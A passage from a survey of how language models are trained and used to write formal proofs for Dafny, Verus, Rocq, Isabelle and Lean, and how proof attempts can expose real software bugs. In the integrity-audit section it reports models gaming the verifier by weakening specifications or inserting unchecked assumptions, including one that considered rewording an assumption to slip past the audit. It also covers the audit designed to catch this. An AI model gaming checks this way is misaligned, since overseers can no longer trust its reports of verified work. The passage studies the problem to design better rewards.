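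Ma and colleagues published such a reward in October 2026. They trained Qwen models on the two main versions of the verification task, which they call annotation repair (writing only the proof annotations) and code generation (writing the code as well). The model has up to 20 turns to check a program, read the errors, run the code and submit answers. Its best submission counts.

Before the model starts, the system counts how many proof obligations of each kind the problem leaves open. Call this number *N* for a given kind, and let *e* be the number of failures of that kind that the verifier reports for a submission. The obligation ratio is a weighted average over the kinds that occur in the problem:

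```
r = max(0, N - e) / N                  for each kind of obligation
ratio = sum of (weight × r) / sum of weights
```

| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Code generation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Fixing the counts in advance stops a model from earning credit for obligations it makes up. For instance, adding `invariant true` to a loop creates an obligation that is trivial to prove, but that obligation isn't in the count.

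Annotation repair also has hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model never sees. The system inserts each one into the submission as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. It leaves out any probe that Dafny could prove without annotations.

The final score starts with the obligation ratio. The system adds 2 if the program fully verifies and passes the integrity audit. It subtracts 1 if the specification has changed, and 3 if the program assumes something it should have proved.

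#### Scoring the linear search

Suppose the task is to restore the annotations of the linear search, and that Dafny can infer that `pos` is never negative and that the loop ends. Without any invariants, Dafny can prove the second postcondition from the loop condition, but the first and third remain open. The two missing invariants become hidden probes, which adds two loop-invariant obligations.

Now suppose the model restores only the invariant `0 <= pos <= a.Length`. Dafny can prove the first postcondition but still not the third, and one of the two probes succeeds. Half of each kind is proved:

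```
ratio = (0.5 × 1/2 + 1.0 × 1/2) / (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.5
```

| Submission | Ratio | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0 | none | 0 |
| First invariant only | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Both invariants | 1 | +2 for a complete proof | 3 |
| `assume false` at the start | 1 | −3 for an unproved assumption | −2 |

A pass-or-fail reward would give the first two submissions the same score. With partial credit, the model can learn that the second is better.

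The credit is cruder in code generation, which has no hidden probes, so the system would count only the search's three postconditions. A correct loop with only its first invariant proves two of them and gets a ratio of 2/3, but so does a program that sets `pos` to the array's length without reading any element. Only the bonus for a complete proof favours the real search.

#### The integrity audit

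The audit runs on every submission, and its result overrides the verifier's. It first extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, allowing changes to layout and comments but rejecting any submission that weakens a postcondition, adds a precondition or deletes a termination measure. It then looks for unchecked assumptions, axioms and instructions telling the verifier to skip part of the program, ignoring any that the problem's author put there.

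Models did try these routes. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rate fell to nearly zero. In one logged case, the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model added an unchecked assumption. The verifier accepted the program, but the audit rejected it. On the next turn, the model wrote about whether a differently worded assumption would be accepted.

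The second half of the audit relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so it can only catch tricks someone has thought of. It also can't help when the supplied specification is weak, which was the problem in Tan's first run.

#### Results

For code generation, Ma and colleagues added a "proof specialist", a copy of the model that they trained only on annotation repair and then froze. It rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the better of the original and rewritten versions counts.

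They compared their reward with two alternatives on held-out DafnyBench problems, using a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation-ratio reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The pass-or-fail run had the same settings, the same amount of training and its own specialist, so the comparison is fair. Partial credit made almost no difference to annotation repair but a very large difference to code generation. Without the specialist, the code generation score was 88.7%, so most of the gain came from the reward. Ma and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint using the same held-out problems they report, which slightly inflates all the trained models' scores. But the gap between 71.0% and 93.5%, which is 28 of the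 124 problems, is too large for this to explain.

Fine-tuning on finished proofs made the model worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that finished proofs show what a solution looks like but not what to try after a failure. The logs fit this explanation. After reinforcement learning, the model almost never gave up after a failed submission, and it recovered more often. In DafnyBench code generation, it eventually turned 54% of failed first submissions into verified programs, up from 38%.

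On SWE-Proof, the code generation score rose from 56.3% to 100%. For each problem, the model wrote a smaller Python program with the behaviour that the real project's fix requires, and proved it correct in the verifier Nagini against a supplied specification. It did not fix the projects themselves. Ma and colleagues say they held out 109 problems, but no whole number out of 109 gives 56.3%, or 87.5%, the score without the specialist. Both figures fit a sample of 32, so the 100% score may come from fewer problems than the paper states.

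Specialised training brought the fairly small Qwen model close to much larger models, but it did not surpass them on proofs. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, scored 97.6% on DafnyBench code generation in the same set-up. On annotation repair, it scored 95.4%, almost 19 points above the trained Qwen model.

### What transferred

Ma and colleagues also tested the trained models on three versions of HumanEval kept out of training. One uses Verus, and the verification training included neither Verus nor Rust.

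| Test set | Verifier used in training? | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | Yes | 54.5% → 70.0% | 67.9% → 92.4% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Yes | 23.1% → 36.4% | 40.7% → 54.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus | No | 9.5% → 13.1% | 17.2% → 36.6% |

The code generation result for Verus is good evidence of transfer. The number of problems solved rose from 16 to 34 out of 93, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.003). The gain on annotation repair is too small to count as evidence (*p* = 0.46).

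Some of the improvement on the other test sets may have come from better tool use, since the trained model sent fewer commands that the system could not read. That can't explain the improvement in Verus code generation, where the share of unreadable turns rose from 51% to 70%, apparently because the model struggled with Rust and Verus syntax. However, Verus works in much the same way as Dafny, so this result only shows transfer between similar languages.

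In a further experiment on SWE-Proof, the model had to submit both a verified Nagini program and a patch for the real project. The share of held-out issues it resolved, judged by the project's hidden tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, a gain that looks like transfer to ordinary programming.

But Ma and colleagues trained the model to write patches. The reward in this stage included the fraction of failing tests that each patch fixed, minus the fraction of working tests that it broke. A complete fix earned a bonus of 3, more than the bonus for a complete proof. So the rise from 59.6% to 72.5% is mainly what one would expect from practising the task.

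The starting model, which scored 59.6%, had already been trained on verification, and the results include no score for the original Qwen model on the same task. So the experiment cannot show whether learning to verify programs made the model better at fixing them.

When the team repeated the patch training without the proof specialist, the share of resolved issues began at 62.4%, reached 68.8% and ended at 63.3%, with no reliable upward trend. This hints that the two halves of the task might be connected, because the specialist edits only proofs and its absence should not otherwise affect the patches. However, the team did only one run of each kind, and the two runs started from different models. With 109 issues, each measurement also has a standard error of about four percentage points.

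### Learning to explain a failed proof

The obligation ratio measures how much of a proof failed, but not why. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a model to explain the failure. Their system, TopoVerus, receives a failed Verus proof and the error message. It first writes a counterexample with a concrete program state, a short trace of what happens from there, and the property that fails. It then writes a repair plan and a new proof.

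In one example, a function goes through a list of daily prices to find the largest profit from buying once and selling later. The faulty invariant required the best profit found so far to be at least as large as the profit from any two days in the whole list. Verus reported only that the invariant did not hold before the loop. TopoVerus gave a counterexample with the prices 5, 3 and 7. Before the loop starts, the best profit found is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 would earn 2. The invariant should therefore cover only the days the loop has already examined.

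Sun and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 461 repairs of 249 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the counterexamples and explanations for these repairs. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the same programs. The reward doesn't check whether a counterexample is valid, so a counterexample earns credit only indirectly, when the proof written after it passes Verus. An automatic check gives zero reward to any answer that changes the code or its specification.

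#### Rewarding the order of invariants

A failed proof often has several problems, and some need fixing before others. In a search through a sorted array, for example, a claim about the elements to the left of an index makes little sense until another invariant keeps the index inside the array. Without that bound, a counterexample to the claim may involve irrelevant positions.

TopoVerus therefore has a second reward, based on which invariants depend on which. The researchers take the invariants from a reference proof and look for inductive sets, meaning sets that can be proved without help from the other invariants. Invariant B depends on invariant A if every inductive set that contains B also contains A. The reward multiplies two fractions:

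```
order reward = (reference invariants found / all reference invariants)
             × (dependencies in the right order / dependencies among those found)
```

The second fraction leaves out invariants that depend on each other, since neither can come first. It counts as 1 if there are no dependencies to check.

The linear search has one dependency under Dafny's rules. The invariant about earlier elements reads `a[j]`, so the invariant that keeps `pos` within the array must come before it. A repair with both invariants in that order earns 1 × 1 = 1. A repair with only one of them earns 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. A repair with both in the wrong order earns 1 × 0 = 0, although the model can still receive the separate reward for passing Verus.

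#### Results and open weights

Sun and colleagues tested several versions of the model on 471 problems from seven Verus test sets. Each version had one run per problem, with up to ten rounds of repair:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with explanations in ordinary prose | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuned with counterexamples | 50.5% |
| The same, then trained with a pass-or-fail reward | 53.7% |
| The same, then trained with the order reward as well (TopoVerus) | 61.6% |

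Counterexamples contributed the most, 11.2 points. The order reward improved on a pass-or-fail reward by 7.9 points. TopoVerus solved 72.2% of problems with three runs at each.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general-purpose model tested, solved about 56% of the problems in one run. The comparison depends heavily on the mix of problems, because 266 of the 471 come from a single test set with disguised variable names. On 53 tasks from real systems software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.5% and TopoVerus 30.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and the comparison did not include stronger ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

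The counterexamples also helped other models. Sun and colleagues took 118 failed proofs and gave three general-purpose models either a TopoVerus counterexample or an ordinary prose explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% of the proofs with the counterexample and 31.4% with the explanation. DeepSeek-V4 repaired 19.5% with the counterexample and 11.9% with the explanation, the 64% relative improvement cited in the paper's abstract. Qwen3-Coder did less than two percentage points better with the counterexample.

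Sun and colleagues have released the weights of TopoVerus and the code for training and testing it, so other researchers can run the model on tasks its makers never tried, including security tests.

#### Faulty proofs and faulty programs

The code in the training problems was correct, because each problem came with a proof that Verus had accepted. The mistakes were in the annotations. In the example with the prices, the function computes the right profit for 5, 3 and 7, and only the claim about the loop is false. So although TopoVerus's counterexamples look like bug reports, with concrete values and a step-by-step account of what goes wrong, these results are not evidence that it can find bugs.

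Someone looking for a vulnerability needs an input that makes the program itself misbehave, so they have to find a bad state that the program can actually reach. A state that breaks a badly chosen invariant may never occur when the program runs. Sun and colleagues also say that TopoVerus's traces are sometimes inaccurate, and an inaccurate trace can still point to the right repair, but an input meant to trigger a real flaw is only useful if it does so.

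Both tasks involve following code through concrete values and looking for the case that its author overlooked. TopoVerus gets more direct practice at this than a model trained only to produce finished proofs. The repair scores don't measure whether this practice would help it find flaws in code that is actually wrong.

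## Models trained to write Coq, Isabelle and Lean proofs

In a proof assistant, the model has to write the proof itself, tactic by tactic. Before each tactic it can read the proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. This gives the model feedback on every step and lets researchers train it on single steps as well as whole proofs.

### A short proof search

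In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) describe a search for a Rocq proof about a loop in a C program. The loop's invariant is that every array element processed so far fits into a signed 32-bit integer. The loop has now reached position `i`, and the model has to show that the invariant still holds with that position included. In simplified form, the proof state is:

```
invariant : every position j with 0 < j < i holds a 32-bit value
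last      : is_sint32 (value at i)
bounds    : 0 < k and k <= i
goal      : -2147483648 <= value at k <= 2147483647
```

The model first applies the invariant to position `k`. Rocq returns a new goal, `k < i`, which the model cannot prove because it has only `k <= i`. This exposes the oversight, so the model goes back and splits the proof into two cases.

If `k < i`, the invariant now applies. If `k = i`, the goal becomes a statement about the value at `i`. The model tries a tactic that looks for a known fact identical to the goal, but this fails because the relevant fact uses the name `is_sint32` instead of the two bounds. The model looks up the definition, replaces the name with it and finishes with `lia`, a tactic for integer arithmetic. The complete proof, again simplified, is short:

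```
intros.
assert (k < i \/ k = i) as [less | equal] by lia.
- apply invariant; assumption.
- rewrite equal. unfold is_sint32 in last. lia.
```

An earlier system, AutoRocq, found the same two cases but never replaced `is_sint32` with its definition. It used the rest of its budget rewriting other parts of the goal.

### Coq: Rango and ProofCoder

Proofs within one software project often resemble each other. In *Rango*, Thompson, Fisher and colleagues (2024) used this similarity to help a small model, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which they fine-tuned on Coq proofs from GitHub. At each step, Rango searches the current project for finished proofs that passed through a similar proof state, as measured by shared names. It also retrieves lemmas that might be useful. The model receives these with the current goals and writes the next tactic. If Coq rejects the tactic, Rango restarts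 the proof, and it keeps trying for up to ten minutes.

Rango proved 32.0% of 10,396 theorems from 12 projects kept out of its fine-tuning data. The best earlier tool tested on the whole set proved 24.8%. More than half of the theorems come from CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, and Rango's success rate on those was about the same as its overall rate.

On a sample of 500 theorems, Rango proved 30.0%, and a version trained without any retrieval proved 18.6%. Removing only the retrieved lemmas lowered the rate to 29.0%, while removing only the similar proofs lowered it to 20.4%. A much simpler version, which just showed the model the text immediately before each theorem, proved 31.3% of the full set. The model seems to need examples from the same project, but they don't have to be carefully chosen.

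In ProofCoder, published in November 2026, Afonso and colleagues gave general-purpose models, with no further training, tools for working on a Rocq proof the way a programmer works on code. The model can inspect the goals at any earlier point, look up definitions and lemmas, and read the source file. When a step fails, it can keep the first part of the proof and rewrite the rest. Before each action, it also writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and a plan.

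The team tested ProofCoder on 200 proof obligations from C programs in a software verification competition and 80 from the Linux kernel. The ProofCoder results here are for the version that could write many tactics at once:

| System | Model | Competition programs | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rango | Fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder | 20.0% | not tested |
| AutoRocq | GPT-4.1 | 35.0% | not tested |
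| AutoRocq | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 36.2% |
| AutoRocq | GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| ProofCoder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 38.8% |
| ProofCoder | GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% | 60.0% |

With GPT-6 Sol, ProofCoder cost about 8 cents per competition problem, half as much as AutoRocq. ProofCoder can keep part of a failed proof. When the team made it start again after every error, as Rango does, its success rate fell from 60.0% to 40.5% on the competition programs, and it fell to 30.0% on the Linux kernel.

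These systems may be more capable than the table suggests, because nobody knows how many of the obligations are provable. The team chose the 200 largest competition problems they could find, of which earlier systems had solved only 88. The improvement since Rango comes from stronger general-purpose models and better scaffolding, not from verification training.

### Isabelle: the seL4 study

*Baldur* (2023), an early system for Isabelle, used a language model to write a complete proof in one go. If Isabelle rejected the proof, a second model, trained for repair, received the failed proof and the error message and tried to fix the proof.

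For larger projects, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, returned to writing proofs one step at a time. They worked on seL4, a verified operating system kernel. It has too few theorems to teach a model much if each proof counts as one example, so they replayed the proofs in Isabelle and recorded the proof state before every step. This turned about 26,000 theorems into 181,887 training examples. They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on these examples.

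The system searches for a proof as follows:

1. It selects up to five of the most promising proof states, and the model proposes 128 possible next steps for each.
2. Isabelle runs the steps. If it rejects one, the system tries simple repairs, such as keeping the lemmas but changing the tactic, or replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with a similar name that does exist.
3. Two conventional tools, QuickCheck and Nitpick, look for counterexamples to the new goals. The system discards any state with a counterexample, since nobody can prove a false goal, and also discards duplicates.
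4. It scores the remaining states and returns to the first step.
5. If the search runs out of budget, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof from the 16 states with the highest scores.

The score is the average log probability that the model gave to the steps leading to a state:

```
score = (log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pL) / L
```

Suppose one state is two steps into a proof, and the model gave those steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Its score is about −1.15. Another state is one step in, with a probability of 0.3 and a score of about −1.20. The search continues from the first state because its score is higher, even though the combined probability of its two steps is only 0.1. Without the division by *L*, the search would tend to favour proofs that had barely started.

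Discarding unprovable states saves a lot of work. For one theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and the tools found counterexamples to 52.3% of the remaining states.

With Mistral-7B, the system proved 2,167 theorems, which He and colleagues report as 77.6% of those they could test. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. An earlier team had fine-tuned a version of Mistral-7B to write whole proofs, and it proved only 7.8%. On theorems from three parts of seL4 absent from the fine-tuning data, the new system's success rate was 69.8%.

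#### Proof lines and expert effort

Most of the theorems the system proved have short proofs. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs run to more than ten lines, so it does less well when He and colleagues count lines instead of theorems. The human proofs of the theorems it solved total 6,235 lines, or 36.2% of all the proof lines in the test theorems, which are a small part of seL4.

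He and colleagues also estimate that the system could save experts 71.1% of their effort. To get this figure, they gave the system the beginning of each human proof, increasing the share of lines until it could complete the rest. They did not test the estimate with experts.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the system needs no help with 77.6% of the theorems, the average saving per theorem should be at least 77.6%. The printed formula doesn't resolve this, because it multiplies by the share of each proof that the expert supplies when it should use the share the expert no longer has to write. The method also gives a one-line proof the same weight as a very long one, and it assumes that an expert would begin every proof correctly. The 36.2% figure is a safer guide to how much proof writing the system can take over completely.

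#### The effect of training, and tests on other projects

Fine-tuning greatly improved the small models. Using the search but not Sledgehammer, Mistral-7B proved none of the theorems before fine-tuning and 59.8% afterwards, while Qwen3-1.7B improved from 0.1% to 57.1%.

DeepSeek v3.2, a large general-purpose model with less specialised training, proved 5.5% of a sample of 200 theorems on its own and 52.0% with tree search, retrieved examples and Sledgehammer. The fine-tuned system proved 70.0% of the same sample. The comparison by He and colleagues did not include a frontier model from late 2026, which might match the fine-tuned system.

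The seL4-trained system also beat the alternatives on four other test sets. Three were Isabelle projects, covering the behaviour of x86 processors, floating-point arithmetic and a program for solving logic problems, and the fourth was made up of loop invariants from a code verification benchmark. On the processor project, which is the most similar to seL4, the system's success rate was 32.5% higher than the baselines'. On the others, the average relative improvement was 36.9%. These tests show that what the model learned from seL4 is useful for other Isabelle proofs, though Sledgehammer already did fairly well on three of the four sets.

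In the failed seL4 searches that the team examined, about 61% of the errors came from steps that named a nonexistent lemma, method or constant. Few of these searches got stuck at the start, and most got more than ten steps into a proof before the budget ran out.

### Lean: Leanstral 1.5

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes an openly available model for writing Lean proofs, released in July 2026. It has 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion of them to process each token (a short unit of text), so it takes little computation to run.

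Mistral AI trained the model in three stages. The first was mid-training, which comes between general pre-training and fine-tuning and usually teaches a model from a large body of more specialised text. The second was supervised fine-tuning on examples, and the third was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called CISPO. As with the Dafny and Verus models, the reward depended on a proof checker.

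The reinforcement learning used two environments. In the first, the model received a theorem statement and had to prove or disprove it. After each failed attempt, it received Lean's error messages and tried again, until it succeeded or used up its budget. In the second, it worked as a coding agent inside a project. It could edit files, run commands and query Lean for the current goals, and its tasks included completing unfinished proofs and building the lemmas they needed. When a task grew too long for the model's memory, the model had to continue from a compressed version of its earlier work. A separate tool checked the finished proofs against a list of the theorems the model was supposed to prove.

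In the first environment, Leanstral had to recognise false statements and disprove them, as well as prove true ones. Most of the Dafny and Verus models lack this practice, since they usually trained on problems that had a valid proof. Mistral AI has since used Leanstral to look for bugs in open-source software.

Leanstral 1.5's main published scores are all in mathematics. It solved every problem in miniF2F, which ranges from elementary exercises to olympiad problems. It also solved 87% of a set of graduate-level algebra problems and 34% of a harder, PhD-level set. On tasks from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, it scored 43.2% with eight attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6% and cost seven times as much.

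On PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, Mistral AI varied how many tokens the model could use in each of eight attempts:

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

The same model solved 7% of the problems with the smallest of these budgets and 87% with the largest. Testers could badly underestimate such a model on a new kind of task if they stop too early.

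Mistral AI began phasing out Leanstral 1.5 in September 2026, but it had already released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

### Does mathematical training help with software?

Leanstral was trained mostly on mathematics, but Mistral AI reports that it is also strong at verifying code. In one case study, it used 2.7 million tokens to prove limits on the running time of insertion and deletion in an AVL tree, a self-balancing tree. This shows that a model trained mainly on mathematics can complete a difficult software proof, but Mistral AI gives no score on a software verification benchmark and no comparison with the model before its mathematical training.

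Earlier results were much less encouraging. Xu and colleagues tested two models trained to prove theorems in Lean on their 600 software proof obligations. With eight attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 3.0% and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 2.2%. General-purpose models proved between 0% and 1.7%, so the specialised training may have helped slightly. But Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, and very little of that ability carried over to the software obligations. More than 64% of its proofs for them ended up repeating meaningless steps.

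Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Goedel-Code-Prover*. Textbooks and online discussions explain many mathematical proofs in ordinary language, but hardly any text explains how to prove a program correct. Mathematicians can also draw on a large library of lemmas, while each new program brings its own functions, about which nobody has proved anything. Software proofs also use different tactics from mathematical ones.

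Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on software proofs. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to produce 281,000 examples of splitting a goal into lemmas and 151,000 examples of proving lemmas. The trained model proved 62.0% of 427 software theorems in Lean, compared with 23.8% for the best of four existing theorem-proving models. It also used a much more elaborate search, so the difference isn't only due to the training data.

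Results on VERINA, one of the three benchmarks they used, help to separate training from search:

| Splits the goal into lemmas | Writes the proofs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained model | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Trained model | 59.2% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 68.8% |

Splitting the goal added about 35 percentage points without special training. Using the trained model for both jobs added another 14 points. Almost all the benefit of training came from fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning added only one to three points. Software-specific training helped, but most of the improvement over a single general-purpose model came from how the system organised the search.

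By October 2026, a general-purpose model could do better than any of these specialised ones. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues built EasyProver around Claude Fable 5 without training the model further (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). Its main agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, which can create more agents themselves. EasyProver used over 300 agents on the hardest proofs.

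EasyProver solved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and proved or refuted all 189 VERINA statements. It also settled 597 of the 600 obligations from Xu and colleagues, who had warned that translation errors might have made some of them unprovable. It proved 588 and showed that nine were false as stated. The very low scores from January 2026 therefore don't reflect what current models can do with these obligations.

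Claude Fable 5's excellent results in both mathematical and software proofs do not show whether the two draw on the same skill, or whether training on one improves the other, because the model probably learned from large amounts of both mathematics and code. To find out, researchers would have to train separate copies of one model on mathematics, on software proofs and on both, then compare them with the same search and budget. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ganguly and colleagues made this comparison.

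Some software proofs are still difficult for EasyProver. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translated the programs into Lean and generated statements about them. The translated programs keep details that a mathematical version would leave out, such as fixed-size integers and array accesses that can fail. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 66.7% of the statements for easy problems and 37.6% of those for hard ones.

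Agents can also handle much larger projects when a proof already exists in another language. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents translated CompCert from Rocq into Lean in six weeks, including the theorem that the whole compiler is correct. The paper warns that Lean would accept a valid proof of a wrongly translated theorem.

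## Bugs found while trying to prove real software correct

The benchmarks and training problems described so far mostly start from correct code. Real software has bugs, and nobody can prove a faulty program correct without fixing it first. Several teams have recently used language models to verify real projects, and some found bugs that years of testing had missed. These results link verification to finding flaws, the earliest stage of an attack, but most come from general-purpose models.

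### From a failed proof to a bug

A correctness proof establishes that a program has some property on every possible input. A bug is an input on which it lacks that property. If `P(x)` means that the program behaves properly on input `x`, the two statements are exact opposites:

```
proof:  for every x, P(x)
bug:    for some x, not P(x)
```

A correctness proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input, and a bug is an input on which it doesn't. So if the program has a bug, no valid proof exists, and a careful attempt to write one will get stuck, often close to the fault. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes the same contrast, with formal verification making "forall" claims and testing making "exists" claims.

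The converse doesn't hold, because a proof can also get stuck when the program is fine. Three small changes to the linear search from the start of this survey each make Dafny reject it, for different reasons:

| Change | A state where the proof fails | Can the program reach it? | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop condition uses `<=` in place of `<` | `pos` equals the array's length | Yes, if the target is absent | The code |
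| The invariant about earlier elements is missing | Array 5, 5; target 5; `pos` is 1 | No, the search would have stopped at 0 | The annotations |
| An extra postcondition requires `pos < a.Length` | Array 4, 9; target 5; `pos` is 2 | Yes | The specification |

Only the change to the loop condition creates a bug. With the missing invariant, the verifier rejects the program because of a state that never occurs. With the extra postcondition, the state does occur, but the program is behaving as intended and the specification is wrong, since the target isn't always in the array. Sometimes a proof attempt fails without any such state, because the solver ran out of time or the model wasn't good enough to find a proof that exists.

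The verifier itself may also be wrong. Alive2 tries to prove that a compiler's optimisations preserve the meaning of a program. Regehr and Livinskii explain in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* that every error it reports comes from a bug in either the compiler or Alive2, and someone has to look closely to find out which.

Even a real bug may be of no use to an attacker. It may produce a slightly wrong answer, or crash a program that only its own user can affect. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026), Keles, a software testing researcher, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in one month of 2026. Keles was proud of the reports but suspected that the bugs might not matter much if billions of users had never run into them. Attackers look for unusual cases on purpose, so a rare bug can still be harmful. But a count of bugs is a poor measure of offensive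 skill unless someone also works out what each bug lets an attacker do.

### Leanstral's search for bugs

Mistral AI tested Leanstral 1.5, its model trained mainly on mathematical proofs, on 57 repositories of Rust code. A tool called Aeneas translated the code into Lean. Leanstral inferred the developers' intent from the code and wrote properties the code should have. It then had four attempts to prove each property and, if those failed, four more to prove the property false.

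Four failed attempts to prove a property might only show that Leanstral wasn't good enough. But if Lean accepts a proof of the negation, the property is false of the translated program, however weak the model that wrote the proof. Leanstral had practised choosing between proving a statement and proving its negation in training.

The process flagged 47 violated properties. According to Mistral AI, 11 of them pointed to genuine bugs, and nobody had previously reported five of those on GitHub. Someone checking the flags by hand would therefore review about four for each genuine bug and nine for each new one.

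Mistral AI does not explain the other 36 flags. If each came with a checked proof of the negation, a weak prover can't be the cause. Leanstral most likely misinterpreted what the developers intended. For example, it might have required a function to work for every number when the rest of the program only passes it small ones. Errors in the translation to Lean could also explain some flags. Either way, the difficulty was in deciding what to prove, as it was for the models that wrote their own specifications on VeriContest and SWE-Proof.

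Mistral AI describes only one bug, an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. Depending on how the developer compiled the library, the bug caused either a crash or a wrong value with no warning. Mistral AI says testing and fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs) would typically miss it, but gives no results from running either on the same code.

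This is a rare case of a verification-trained model finding unknown bugs in real software, but Mistral AI does not say how many properties Leanstral tried or how many bugs it missed. It also gives no results for another model in the same pipeline, or for Leanstral's starting model before its training on proofs, so how much that training helped is unknown. Aeneas works on the part of Rust in which the compiler already prevents most memory-safety faults, so the test largely left out these faults, which cause many serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ software. The test also covered only finding bugs, since Mistral AI reports no attempt to exploit any of the 11.

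### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

A far larger project followed in October 2026, when Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs during the work that had gone unnoticed for years.

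All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, developers write a small program, or entry point, that passes an input to some of the library's functions. A fuzzer then runs the program on many different inputs and watches for crashes. This finds many bugs, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a fuzzer trying a million per second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

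Anthropic and Theorem turned these fuzz tests into theorems. Each theorem covers one entry point and every input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It states that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the developers placed in the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project took a few weeks.

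Because Claude used existing fuzz tests, it did not have to guess what each library was for, which is the step that probably caused most of Leanstral's wrong flags. The developers had already chosen which functions to test, and "does not crash" is a reasonable requirement for almost any program. The theorems are modest, however, because a library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy them as long as it did not crash.

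*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. It gives some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not caught. OpenNET reports that they included logic errors and buffer overflows, in which a program accesses memory beyond the space set aside for some data. At least one of the overflows is listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. So some of these bugs matter for security, but the total doesn't show how many an attacker could use.

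It is also hard to tell how much the proofs contributed. Claude can find vulnerabilities just by reading code, and it had to read all of this code closely to write the proofs, so it may have noticed some of the bugs before it got stuck on a proof obligation. The proofs certainly add thoroughness, because Rocq will not accept a proof until it accounts for every path through the program, whereas a model that is only reading code can stop when nothing looks wrong.

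Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python should behave. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard Python interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases.

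#### The modelled computer and real ones

The crash theorems apply to a simplified computer, where each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built into one file. The proofs don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, by loading libraries when the program starts, or by misbehaving hardware. EconoTimes also notes that the guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so other parts of the same libraries may still have bugs.

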